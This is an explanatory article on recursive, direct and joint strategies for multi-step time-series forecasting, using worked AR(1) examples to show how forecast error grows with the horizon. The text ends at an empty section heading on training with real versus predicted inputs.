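# Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting: how errors grow with the horizon

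## What are recursive and direct multi-step forecasts?

Multi-step forecasting is the prediction of several future values of a time series, a sequence of measurements taken over time such as hourly electricity demand or monthly unemployment. Many forecasting models predict only the next value. To forecast six months ahead, a forecaster can train a model to predict the next month and apply it six times, each time treating the latest prediction as if it were an observation. This is the recursive strategy. In the direct strategy, the forecaster trains a separate model for each number of months ahead, so one model predicts the value six months away from today's data in a single step. The recursive strategy is older and more intuitive, but Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, trace the case for direct forecasts back at least to a 1961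 paper by the statistician David Cox.

A forecast's horizon, written h, is the number of steps ahead being forecast. For monthly data, a forecast of the value six months from now has horizon 6.

### A one-step model

Suppose a weather station records, on eight successive days, how many degrees warmer or colder than the seasonal average the day was. The (invented) readings are

+3, +3, +1, 0, +1, −2, +2, +4.

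A model of this series takes some of the past values as inputs. These inputs are its lags: a model with one lag uses only today's value, a model with two lags uses today's and yesterday's. The simplest model in wide use has one lag and is linear. It is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

yₜ₊₁ = c + φyₜ + εₜ₊₁.

Here yₜ is the value on day t, c is a constant, φ (phi) is a coefficient, and εₜ₊₁ is a random disturbance that averages zero and can't be predicted on day t. MATILDA's *Autoregressive models*, a guide from Utrecht University, explains that the coefficient measures how much of today's value carries over to tomorrow. If φ = 0.5 and today is four degrees above average, tomorrow tends to be two degrees above average. An AR(p) model uses the last p values, each with its own coefficient. Because the temperature series already measures departures from an average, c can stay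 at zero, so φ is the only number to estimate.

To estimate a forecasting model, the forecaster pairs past inputs with the values that followed them. The forecaster pairs each day's value with the next day's to predict one day ahead, or with the value three days later to predict three days ahead.

| Input day | Input value | Target of the one-step model (next day) | Target of the three-step model (three days later) |
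|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +1 | −2 | +4 |
| 6 | −2 | +2 | not yet known |
| 7 | +2 | +4 | not yet known |

Fitting the one-step model means choosing the φ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between φ × input and target. This sum is quadratic in φ and is smallest when φ equals the sum of input × target divided by the sum of input². For the one-step column, the products add up to 14 and the squared inputs to 28, so φ = 0.5.

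### Three days ahead, in two ways

The recursive forecast starts from the last reading, +4, and halves it to get +2 for day 9. Day 9 has not happened yet, so the forecaster uses the prediction in place of a reading and halves it to get +1 for day 10, then halves that to get +0.5 for day 11. For an AR(1) model, this is the same as multiplying the last reading by φʰ, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for day 11. Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, describes this as powering up the one-step estimates. The model is fitted once, and the same estimate of φ is raised to a different power for each horizon.

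The direct forecast for day 11 uses the last column of the table. Its products add up to 5 and its squared inputs to 20, so the three-step coefficient is 5/20 = 0.25 and the forecast is 0.25 × 4 = +1. The calculation doesn't use predictions for day 9 or day 10. Forecasting those days too would take a separate model for each. The model for day 9 is the one-step model again. The two-step model, fitted in the same way to the six available pairs, has a coefficient of −2/24, or about −0.08, and predicts −0.33 for day 10.

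The recursive forecasts are +2, +1, +0.5 and the direct forecasts are +2, −0.33, +1. The direct path zigzags because the forecaster fits a separate model for each horizon and nothing ties the models together. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) warn in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* that direct models can produce a broken curve where the best forecast is a smooth trend.

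The direct strategy has less training data at longer horizons. In the table, the one-step model has seven rows to learn from and the three-step model has five. In general, a series of T values yields T − p − h + 1 rows for a direct model with p lags. The lost rows are a serious problem only when the series is short. The direct strategy also needs a separate model for each step. Nixtla's *One model per horizon*, a documentation page for the forecasting library mlforecast, gives the example of training ten models for a ten-step forecast. The library uses the recursive strategy by default.

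A recursive model with one lag has no observed inputs left after the first step, while a model with more lags has some for a little longer. Here are the inputs a two-lag model would use for the same station.

| Day to forecast | Horizon | Inputs of the recursive model | Inputs of the direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +4, +2 | +4, +2 |
| 10 | 2 | forecast for day 9, +4 | +4, +2 |
| 11 | 3 | forecasts for days 10 and 9 | +4, +2 |
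| 12 | 4 | forecasts for days 11 and 10 | +4, +2 |

From day 11 onwards, every input to the recursive model is one of its own predictions. This happens with any number of lags once the horizon exceeds that number, and Ben Taieb and colleagues identify this as the point past which the strategy is most exposed to accumulating error. The readings of +4 and +2 still influence the forecast for day 12, but only through the earlier forecasts.

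The joint strategy trains one model that predicts all the horizons at once, such as a neural network with one output for each of the next three days. The model doesn't use its own predictions as inputs, and because the horizons share one set of parameters, it can account for the dependence between them. Hybrid methods combine the recursive and direct strategies.

### The same strategies under other names

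The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader who moves from one paper to the next can easily mistake one strategy for another.

| Strategy | Other names |
|---|---|
| Recursive | iterated, plug-in, multi-stage, iterated multi-step (IMS), autoregressive |
| Direct | independent, direct multi-step (DMS) |
| Joint | multi-input multi-output (MIMO), multiple-output, multi-step; in neural-network papers often also direct multi-step (DMS) |

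Economists mostly call the two strategies "iterated" and "direct". Chevillon's survey abbreviates them as IMS and DMS, where DMS means a new estimate for each horizon. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead use DMS for models that produce the whole future window at once, which makes them joint. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) defines all three strategies separately, but it also uses "direct multi-step" for models that output every step in a single pass. Zeng and colleagues call the strategy of feeding predictions back "autoregressive". In statistics, that word describes a model that regresses a series on its own past, and such a model can also be used for direct forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues call all their forecasts "recursive", including the direct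 ones, because they re-estimate every model each month as new data arrive.

### Measuring forecast error

Forecasts are usually judged by their mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes one large error count for more than several small ones that add up to the same size. At any horizon, the forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the available information, weighted by their probabilities.

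An MSE is hard to judge on its own because it depends on the units and on how erratic the series is. Comparisons of strategies therefore tend to report the ratio of two MSEs on the same data, where 1 means a tie. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, divide the recursive MSE by the direct one, so a value below 1 favours recursion. Marcellino and colleagues divide the direct MSE by the recursive one.

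The errors must come from forecasts that could really have been made, so a rolling-origin test goes back to many past dates, called forecast origins, and forecasts from each using only the data available at that date. The eight temperatures allow a very small test of three-day forecasts, with origins on days 4 and 5. On day 4, the four readings so far give a one-step coefficient of 12/19, or 0.63, and a three-step coefficient of 0. The day 4 reading is itself 0, so both strategies predict 0 for day 7, which turns out to be +2. On day 5, the reading is +1 and the one-step coefficient is still 0.63, so the recursive forecast for day 8 is 0.63³ × 1 = 0.25. The three-step model now has two training rows and a coefficient of 0.17, so the direct forecast is 0.17. Day 8 turns out to be +4. Averaged over the two origins, the recursive MSE is 9.02 and the direct MSE is 9.35, a ratio of 0.97. Two origins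 are far too few to rank the strategies.

A realistic test has the same form. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 48 origins seven days apart and forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from each, which makes 54,720 forecasts per model. Splitting the days at random into training and test sets, as is common elsewhere in machine learning, could have let a model learn from days later than the ones it had to predict. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) covers a subtler form of this leakage, in which smoothing or rescaling the whole series before setting the test period aside lets later values affect earlier ones. Direct models must also leave out training pairs whose targets fall after the forecast origin. For a three-step model forecasting from day 5, this excludes the pair that links day 3 to day 6.

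Instead of a rolling origin, an evaluation can use a fixed one, a single date from which every method forecasts. This is simple and hard to cheat on, which suits competitions, but it gives only one error per series at each horizon, and that error may reflect unusual conditions in those weeks. With many origins, the forecaster must also decide how much history to keep. An expanding window keeps all data up to the origin. A rolling window has a constant length and drops the oldest data as it moves, which helps if the distant past no longer resembles the present.

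### Where the error comes from

Two forecasting methods can have similar errors for different reasons. Suppose four forecasters apply the same method to different stretches of the station's records, then forecast the same day from the same current readings. The best possible forecast for that day is +2. Under method A, the four forecasts are 3, 3, 3 and 3. Under method B, they are 0, 4, 1 and 3. Method A is always one degree too high, and this consistent offset is its bias. Method B is right on average, but its forecasts depend heavily on which stretch of data each forecaster used. Their scatter around their own average is the method's variance, here (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5.

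Bias and variance combine in a simple way. Ben Taieb and Atiya, in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, write the MSE at horizon h as a sum of three terms:

MSEₕ = Nₕ + Bₕ + Vₕ.

Nₕ is the noise, Bₕ the squared bias and Vₕ the variance. Method A adds 1² = 1 to the noise and method B adds 2.5, so method A has the lower MSE even though it is wrong every time. The noise is the same for both methods because it is a property of the series. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* that the noise typically grows with the horizon whatever the model.

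The error in a forecast several steps ahead can also be sorted by its origin. Irreducible error is the noise term, the error that even the best possible forecast would make. Error in the fitted model arises because the forecaster has limited data (estimation variance) or because the chosen class of models does not contain the process that produced the data (misspecification), as when a linear model is fitted to a nonlinear series. Propagated error is the error that a mistake in an earlier prediction causes in a later one that uses it as an input. It is part of the bias and variance of recursive forecasts at longer horizons, so it does not add a fourth term to the sum.

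The temperature example shows all three errors. Suppose the process is an AR(1) with φ = 0.6, so the fitted 0.5 is a little low. The best forecasts from +4 are then +2.4 for day 9 and +1.44 for day 10, while the recursive forecasts are +2 and +1. The shortfall of 0.44 on day 10 has two parts. Even with the ideal input of 2.4, the fitted coefficient would have given 1.2, which is 0.24 too low. The other 0.20 is propagated error, which arises because the input was 2 instead of 2.4. If day 10 then turns out at +3, the remaining 1.56 degrees are irreducible. The direct forecast for day 10 contains no propagated error, but at −0.33 it is 1.77 below the best forecast because six training rows were too few to estimate its coefficient accurately.

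## Why does uncertainty grow with the horizon even when the model is perfect?

Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with c = 0 and φ = 0.9, a forecaster knows this exactly, and today's value is 10. The best forecasts are 9 for tomorrow and 8.1 for the day after. Then a shock of +1 arrives tomorrow and another of +0.5 the day after, so the series moves to 10 and then to 9.5. Tomorrow's forecast is off by 1 and the next day's by 1.4. Of that 1.4, 0.5 comes from the new shock and 0.9 from the earlier one, because the series carries 90% of each value forward. The forecaster made no mistake, since neither shock had happened when the forecasts were issued.

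The same thing happens at any horizon. Substituting the AR(1) equation into itself h − 1 times gives

yₜ₊ₕ = φʰyₜ + εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁.

The term φʰyₜ is the forecast, and the rest is the error, a weighted sum of shocks that have yet to occur. The shocks are independent of one another, so their variances add. If each shock has variance 1, the error variance at horizon h is

1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾.

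The forecast is right on average, so this variance is also its MSE. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* lecture slides give the sum in closed form as (1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²), which holds for any φ except 1 and −1.

| φ | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 12 | Limit as h grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.84 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 | none |
| 1.1 | 1 | 5.45 | 42.1 | none |

### Levelling off, square-root growth and explosion

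With φ = 0.9, the effect of old shocks fades, so each extra step adds less to the error variance than the step before. The error variance approaches 5.26, the variance of the series itself, because the best forecast approaches the series' average as the horizon grows. A one-step forecast removes 81% of that variance, a four-step forecast 43% and a twelve-step forecast only 8%. With φ = 0.6, the value assumed earlier for the temperature station, the error variance levels off within a few days, reaching 1.54 at four days against a limit of 1.56.

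Kushnarev (2025) derives the same pattern in the course notes *25 Spring 439/639 TSA* for a wide family of linear models, in which each value is a weighted sum of current and past shocks. The h-step error contains only the h most recent shocks, which happen after the forecast is made. Its variance is the shock variance times the sum of the first h squared weights. If the series is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and the dependence between its values don't change over time, the error variance rises towards the variance of the series as h grows. Some series reach that limit in a few steps. For example, if each value depends only on the current shock and the two before it, the error variance equals the series variance at horizon 3, because none of those shocks has happened when the forecast is made.

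Economic forecasts become uninformative within a few quarters. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested the average forecasts of professional forecasters for the G7 countries and the euro area, which Consensus Economics collects for up to six quarters ahead. One test compares the MSE of the forecasts with the variance of the outcome, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. Forecasts of GDP growth were informative for only two quarters on average across countries, and forecasts of the main macroeconomic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. A better forecaster might have passed the tests at longer horizons, so the results don't establish a limit on the economy's predictability. The choice of target also matters. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work by Galbraith and Tkacz, who found that forecasts of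 quarter-on-quarter GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while those of year-on-year growth were informative for about four. Year-on-year growth is easier to forecast at short horizons because it includes quarters that have already happened, such as two of the four quarters when the forecast is for two quarters ahead.

With φ = 1, the series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock, and no shock fades. The error variance equals h, so the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error, grows with the square root of h. It is 1 at one step, 2 at four steps and 3.46 at twelve. Adding a constant drift moves the forecasts up or down but, as Kushnarev shows, does not change their error variance.

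With φ = 1.1, the series amplifies every shock. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 6.5 at twelve steps, and at long horizons it grows by about 10% per step. But the series also grows. If it starts at 100, the twelve-step forecast is 314, and 6.5 is only about 2% of that. An epidemic grows this way early on, when each case leads to more than one new case.

Errors grow with the horizon under either strategy. The recursive forecast is φʰyₜ, and the best direct coefficient linking today's value to the value h steps later is also φʰ. When φ is known, both strategies give the same forecast and make the same error, because neither has access to future shocks. Growth in errors is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a recursive model's mistakes are carrying over from one step to the next.

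### Why the best possible error cannot fall

The same result holds for stationary series outside the linear family. Suppose we forecast next December's value twice, once in October and once in November. The November forecaster has all the October data plus one more month, and could always ignore the new month and repeat the October forecast. The best November forecast is therefore at least as accurate, on average, as the best October forecast.

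This compares two forecasts of the same date, whereas a forecaster usually wants to compare one-month and two-month forecasts made on the same day for different dates. If the series is stationary, the result applies to that comparison too, because the expected squared error of a two-month forecast is the same whichever month it targets. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, use this result to test whether forecasters use their information well. If the MSE of a forecaster's predictions falls as the horizon grows, the predictions can't all be optimal.

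The result can fail if the volatility of the series changes. US output growth became much steadier around 1984, in what economists call the Great Moderation. A one-year forecast made in 1982 was for the volatile year 1983, while a three-year forecast made then was for the calmer 1985, so the longer forecast could well have had the smaller expected error. Patton and Timmermann show that the result still holds when both forecasts are for the same date.

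The argument also holds only if the later forecaster keeps all the earlier information. A model with one lag discards most of it. Suppose a monthly series depends only on its value a year earlier, yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁₂ + εₜ, with shock variance 1. The variance of the series is 5.26, as before. Here are the lowest MSEs a forecaster can reach using the whole past and using only the latest value.

| Horizon (months) | Whole past | Latest value only |
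|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.26 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.26 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.81 | 5.26 |
| 24 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

When the forecast uses the whole past, the MSE stays flat for a year and then rises. When it uses only the latest value, the one-month forecast of December is no better than the average, because November's value contains no information about December's. The twelve-month forecast is excellent because the latest value is then last December's. The one-lag forecast made in November does not use that value, so it lacks the information that the forecast made eleven months earlier had.

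Patton and Timmermann give the example of an AR(2) with coefficients 0.1 on the latest value and 0.8 on the one before. A forecaster who uses a single lag and fits a separate model for each horizon has an MSE of 75% of the series variance at one step and 28% at two steps. With both lags, the best forecasts would have MSEs of about 27% at both horizons, slightly higher at two steps. The large error at one step comes from the missing lag. Patton and Timmermann suggest that the forecaster should at least forecast the coming period with the two-step forecast made one period earlier, or better, improve the models.

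Any claim about how predictable a series is must therefore specify the inputs. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) measures predictability as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the future value. Its example is a hypothetical monthly series that is usefully predictable 1 to 4 months ahead and again at 11 to 13 months, but not in between. A forecaster who stopped at the first unpredictable month would miss the seasonal horizons. Adding an indicator that moves ahead of the series could also make months 6 to 8 predictable, which refining the original model could not do.

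Real monthly series show a similar bump. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, estimated how much information the latest value alone carries about later ones in about 48,000 series from M4, a large forecasting competition. The median estimate fell by 51% to 61% between horizons of 1 and 18 months, depending on the category of series, but all six categories had a local peak near 12 months. The estimates were only weakly related to how accurately two standard methods forecast each series (rank correlations of 0.11 and 0.13), partly because a single outcome is a noisy measure of accuracy. The relationship is clearer in groups of series, with a typical scaled error 29% lower for one method and 37% lower for the other in the most predictable tenth than in the least predictable tenth.

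### When the series is nonlinear

In an AR(1), a shock shrinks or grows by the same factor wherever the series happens to be. In a nonlinear series, the factor depends on the current value. Suppose yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + εₜ₊₁, where f is a curve and the shocks are normally distributed with variance σ². The one-step error variance is σ². For two steps, Ben Taieb and Atiya approximate the curve near the one-step forecast by its slope f′ and its curvature f″, and find an error variance of about

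σ²(1 + f′²) + ½σ⁴f″².

The 1 in the brackets comes from the second step's shock, and the f′² comes from the first shock, which is multiplied by the slope of the curve at the second step. In an AR(1), the slope is φ and the curvature is zero, so the formula reduces to 1 + φ² when σ² = 1.

The last term comes from the curvature of f. On a curve, upward and downward shocks of the same size don't have equal and opposite effects. The first shock changes the next value by about f′ε + ½f″ε². The squared part has mean ½σ²f″, which the best forecast includes, and variance ½σ⁴f″². This variance grows with the fourth power of σ, while the other terms grow with its square. With a slope of 0.8, a curvature of 1 and σ = 0.5, the slope and the new shock contribute 0.41 to the forecast variance and the curvature contributes 0.03. Doubling σ raises these contributions to 1.64 and 0.5.

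Because the slope varies, uncertainty depends on where the forecast starts, and from some starting points it can shrink as the horizon grows. Suppose the curve has a slope of 2 where the series will be tomorrow and is flat where it will be the day after. Ignoring curvature, the two-step variance is 5σ², but the three-step variance is only about σ², because the flat part of the curve maps all the possible values to nearly the same place. The argument from nested information still holds, because it concerns the average error over all starting points.

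### Chaotic systems

Errors can grow even when a series has no shocks. In a chaotic system, the next value follows exactly from the current one, but tiny differences between starting points grow until the paths are unrelated. A standard example is the rule yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ(1 − yₜ), which keeps the series between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and so on, and reaches 0.55 after twelve steps. Starting from 0.3001, it gives almost the same values at first but reaches 0.15 after twelve steps. A forecaster who knows the rule perfectly but can measure the starting value only to three decimal places can't tell which of these paths the series will follow.

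On average, a small initial error δ grows to about δe^(λh) after h steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate. The growth is uneven. In the example, the gap shrinks from 0.0004 to 0.0001 between the second and third steps before it widens again. If a forecast is useful only while its error stays below some tolerance Δ, the useful horizon is about

h = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

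The horizon depends on the initial error only through its logarithm, so halving the error adds ln 2/λ to the horizon, however accurate the measurement already was. For the rule above, λ = ln 2, so halving the initial error extends the horizon by exactly one step. Extending it by ten steps would take a measurement about a thousand times as precise.

An AR(1) with φ = 1.1 also amplifies an initial error by a constant factor on average, but its values grow without bound. The chaotic series stays between 0 and 1, so its errors stop growing once they are as large as its usual variation, and from then on no forecast beats the series' average. With φ = 0.9, an initial error shrinks by 10% at each step, so measuring today's value more precisely hardly improves a distant forecast.

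A direct model for a chaotic series starts from the same imprecise reading as a recursive one, so it has the same limit on how far ahead it can forecast. Only better information about the starting point, such as a reading from a more precise instrument or earlier readings that narrow down the current value, can extend that limit.

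## What happens to a model's errors when its predictions become its inputs?

A fitted model is never exactly right, and the recursive strategy applies it to inputs that are also slightly wrong. Chevillon calls these inputs "pseudo information". After the first step, each forecast contains a new error from the model and whatever remains of the earlier errors.

### From one step to the next

Let f be the true one-step rule and f̂ the fitted one. Applying f repeatedly from today's value gives a path m₁, m₂, and so on, which for a linear series is the best forecast at each horizon. Applying f̂ gives the recursive forecasts ŷ₁, ŷ₂, and so on. The model's error at horizon h is eₕ = ŷₕ − mₕ = f̂(ŷₕ₋₁) − f(mₕ₋₁). Adding and subtracting f̂(mₕ₋₁) splits it in two:

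eₕ = [f̂(mₕ₋₁) − f(mₕ₋₁)] + [f̂(ŷₕ₋₁) − f̂(mₕ₋₁)].

The first bracket is the error that the fitted model would make even with the right input. Call it uₕ. The second is the change in the model's output when its input moves from mₕ₋₁ to ŷₕ₋₁, which is roughly the earlier error times the slope of f̂. Writing sₕ for that slope,

eₕ ≈ uₕ + sₕeₕ₋₁.

For a linear model this is exact. In the temperature station example, the true coefficient is 0.6, the fitted coefficient is 0.5 and the last reading is +4.

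| Day | Best forecast | Recursive forecast | New error | Carried over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.40 | 2.00 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.00 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.27 |

From day 11, most of the error is propagated, but the total falls because the slope of 0.5 halves every old error at each step and the new errors shrink as the forecast approaches the average.

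When a model uses several lags, a wrong prediction enters it more than once, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, replaces the single slope. For a model with coefficients b₁ and b₂ on the last two values, the recursion is eₕ = uₕ + b₁eₕ₋₁ + b₂eₕ₋₂. With the coefficients 0.1 and 0.8 from Patton and Timmermann's example, a single error of 1 falls to 0.1 at the next step, then rises to 0.81, falls to 0.16 and rises again to 0.66.

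Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, write the error after k steps in the same way, as a sum of one-step errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps since. They forecast a cement kiln's emissions minute by minute for an hour, using the last 25 minutes of readings. The recursive forecasts diverged from the measurements within the first few minutes, while a joint model did better. Its average error for nitrogen oxides, over 3,000 randomly chosen starting times, levelled off at about 7% after nine minutes. Fayaz and colleagues attribute the recursive failures to compounding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some of the recursive forecasts had physically inconsistent trends from the first step, when every input was still a real reading.

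Comparing a recursive forecast with the same model given the true values at each step can overestimate propagated error, because the true values contain shocks that happened after the forecast date. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this comparison for neural forecasters that feed back a block of values at a time, and reports that the gap in error grows with the number of blocks. In the AR(1) example with a known φ of 0.9, the later shocks alone raise the error variance at twelve steps from 1 to 4.84. Isolating propagation requires a comparison with the best forecast from the same starting date.

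### The worst case

Suppose the one-step error is never larger than ε and the slope is never steeper than L in either direction. L is called the Lipschitz constant. The recursion then gives an error of at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after h steps

|eₕ| ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹) = ε(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1),

or εh when L = 1. The last column of the table below replaces the worst case with one-step errors that are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.

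| L | Worst case, h = 10, ε = 1 | Worst case, h = 30, ε = 1 | Standard deviation with independent errors, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 164 | 5.2 |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this bound for random systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and it may plan those actions by running a learned model of its surroundings forward. Their bound limits the distance between the predicted and true probability distributions, using the smaller of the model's and the real system's Lipschitz constants.

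The real system's constant matters because the error can be split in a second way. For day 10 at the station, the forecaster could measure the new error at the predicted input of 2, which gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, and multiply the old error of 0.40 by the true coefficient, which gives 0.24. The total is still 0.44, so how much of an error counts as propagated depends partly on how it is split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that long runs can amplify small errors very quickly if the learned model is not contractive, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is not below 1. But by Asadi and colleagues' theorem, a contractive real system is enough to keep the error bounded, as long as the model's one-step error stays below ε at the inputs it receives.

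Real errors usually stay well below the bound. They would reach it only if every one-step error were as large as possible, every slope were as steep as possible, and all the errors added up in the same direction. Errors of both signs partly cancel, as in the last column of the table. A negative slope also makes errors cancel. If the slope is −0.9 and each new error is exactly 1, the total after ten steps is 0.34, although L is 0.9 and the bound is 6.5. On a curve, the steepest slope may apply only in a few places. The chaotic rule yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ(1 − yₜ) has slopes as steep as 4, so the bound at ten steps is about 350,000 times ε, but the series always stays between 0 and 1.

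The bound also depends on how the forecaster measures the distance between input windows. When the model uses two or more lags, the next window includes a copy of the latest input, so any error in that input carries over at full size. With the ordinary distance, L is therefore at least 1 and the bound keeps growing, even for a stable series in which every error eventually fades.

The one-step errors may not cancel either, because they all come from the same fitted model and so are not independent. In the station example they were all negative, because the coefficient was too low and the forecasts stayed above zero.

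### A slightly wrong coefficient

Suppose the true autoregressive coefficient is 0.90 and the forecaster estimates it as 0.92, a typical error with about 475 observations. Starting from a value of 1, the recursive forecast at horizon h is 0.92ʰ and the best forecast is 0.90ʰ. The gap between them is 0.020 at one step, 0.086 at ten and 0.040 at thirty. It grows at first because each step applies the wrong coefficient again, then shrinks because both forecasts approach the series' average of zero.

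| Horizon | True 0.90, fitted 0.92 | True 1, fitted 0.98 | True 1, fitted 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.183 | 0.219 |
| 30 | 0.040 | 0.455 | 0.811 |
| 365 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 1,376 |

If the series is a random walk, the error compounds when the estimated coefficient is above 1. When the estimate is below 1, the forecast decays towards zero while the best forecast stays at the starting value, so the gap between them grows but can't exceed the size of the starting value. In general, the gap diverges exponentially only if the true or the fitted coefficient is greater than 1 in absolute value.

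*The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) makes the common claim that errors always grow when a model's predictions become its inputs. It writes the error as the difference between powers of the estimated and true coefficients, and concludes that over the 365 steps of a daily model even a minor error in the coefficient "leads to exponential divergence". But for a stable series with a stable estimate, that difference eventually shrinks toward zero. If the true coefficient is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.92, the gap after 365 steps is less than a ten-trillionth of the starting value.

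The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much an error distorts the forecast. A series that keeps half of its deviation from the mean from one month to the next keeps about 97.7% of it from one day to the next. An error in the coefficient distorts the forecast most about 43 steps ahead in the daily model and one or two steps ahead in the monthly model, which is about the same date.

In Moreira's experiment on 13 years of Portuguese public contracts for IT services, forecasting a year in 365 daily steps instead of 12 monthly ones did not generally make errors increase sharply. The error is the gap between the forecast total and the actual total. The Holt-Winters method, however, missed by 426% with daily data, possibly because it extends a fitted trend in a straight line, so an error in the trend adds up at every step. Repeating the last value, which amounts to a recursive model with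 a coefficient of 1, missed by 26% with monthly data and 24% with daily data. A recurrent neural network missed by 20% with monthly data, 36% with two-week data and 4% with daily data, though these figures come from a single random seed.

Green and colleagues treat coefficient errors more generally, approximating a recursive model's estimation variance at horizon h as its one-step variance times an amplification factor. They calculate this factor from the Jacobian of the h-step coefficients with respect to the one-step coefficients. For an AR(1), the h-step coefficient is φʰ and its derivative is hφʰ⁻¹. With φ = 0.9, a small coefficient error has 3.9 times its one-step effect at ten steps, 1.4 times at thirty, and less than its one-step effect from 35 steps on. With φ = 0.5, the effect is never larger than at one step. In simulations of models with two lags, the formula matched the measured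 variance almost perfectly when the readings had little measurement noise, but less well when they were noisy, because noise biases the fitted coefficients.

The wrong coefficient barely affects accuracy in the 0.92 example. If the shocks have variance 1, it adds at most 0.04 to the MSE, which is less than 1% of the irreducible error at every horizon.

A constant bias doesn't fade, because the model adds it regardless of how far the forecast is from the average. If the coefficient is right but the model adds b too much at every step, for example because the constant c is wrong, the forecast is too high by b at the first step, b + φb at the second, and b/(1 − φ) in the long run. With φ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it is 0.65 too high at ten steps and eventually 1 too high. This is also the worst case of the bound, since every new error has the same size and sign. With φ = 1, the error grows by b per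 step without limit.

### Feeding back an average

A recursive forecast from a nonlinear model can be wrong even when the model is perfect. Suppose the true rule is f(x) = 2.5x(1 − x) plus a shock with a standard deviation of 0.1, and today's value is 0.4. The best forecast for tomorrow is f(0.4) = 0.6, and feeding it back gives f(0.6) = 0.600 for the day after. But tomorrow's value won't be exactly 0.6. If the shock is either +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chances, tomorrow's value is 0.5 or 0.7. The rule turns 0.5 into 0.625 and 0.7 into 0.525, which average 0.575, so the recursive forecast is 0.025 too high. Normally distributed shocks with the same standard deviation give the same answer, because f is quadratic.

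The recursive forecast is therefore 0.025 too high. Economists call it the plug-in forecast because it puts the average of tomorrow's possible values into the rule. The best forecast instead averages the rule's outputs. The two forecasts are equal if the rule is a straight line, but differ by about ½σ²f″ if it has curvature f″, which is −5 here. Ben Taieb and Atiya show that this bias remains even when the training set is so large that the one-step model is almost perfect, while the bias of the direct strategy falls to about zero.

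In this example, the squared bias adds about 5% to the irreducible error at two steps. With shocks twice as large, the plug-in bias is four times as large, and its square adds 14%. The bias need not accumulate over further steps. For the third day, the plug-in forecast is again 0.600, and the true average is 0.577.

Ben Taieb and Atiya also say that a high estimation variance tends to make the bias worse, but their formula doesn't always support this. If forecasters trained on different samples make one-step predictions that scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their two-step forecasts average 0.594. This is closer to the true mean of 0.575 than the 0.600 they would get without the scatter. The scatter has the same effect as a small part of the spread that the plug-in forecast ignores. The MSE is still higher, because the scatter adds more variance than it removes in squared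 bias.

Lin and Granger (1994), in *Forecasting from non‐linear models in practice*, noted that multi-step forecasting is not straightforward even with a simple nonlinear model. They compared several methods for two-step forecasts in a simulation and suggested that fitting a new model for each horizon may be satisfactory.

A forecaster can remove the bias and still use the recursive strategy by simulating paths. She adds a random shock to the one-step forecast, feeds the result back into the model, and repeats both steps until the last horizon. She simulates thousands of paths this way and averages their values at each horizon. She can draw the shocks from the model's past one-step errors. The average approaches 0.575 as the number of paths grows, and the spread of the paths can serve as a prediction interval. If f̂ differs from f, however, the simulated average is the average for the wrong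 process, and simulating more paths can't correct it.

### Training on real values, running on predicted ones

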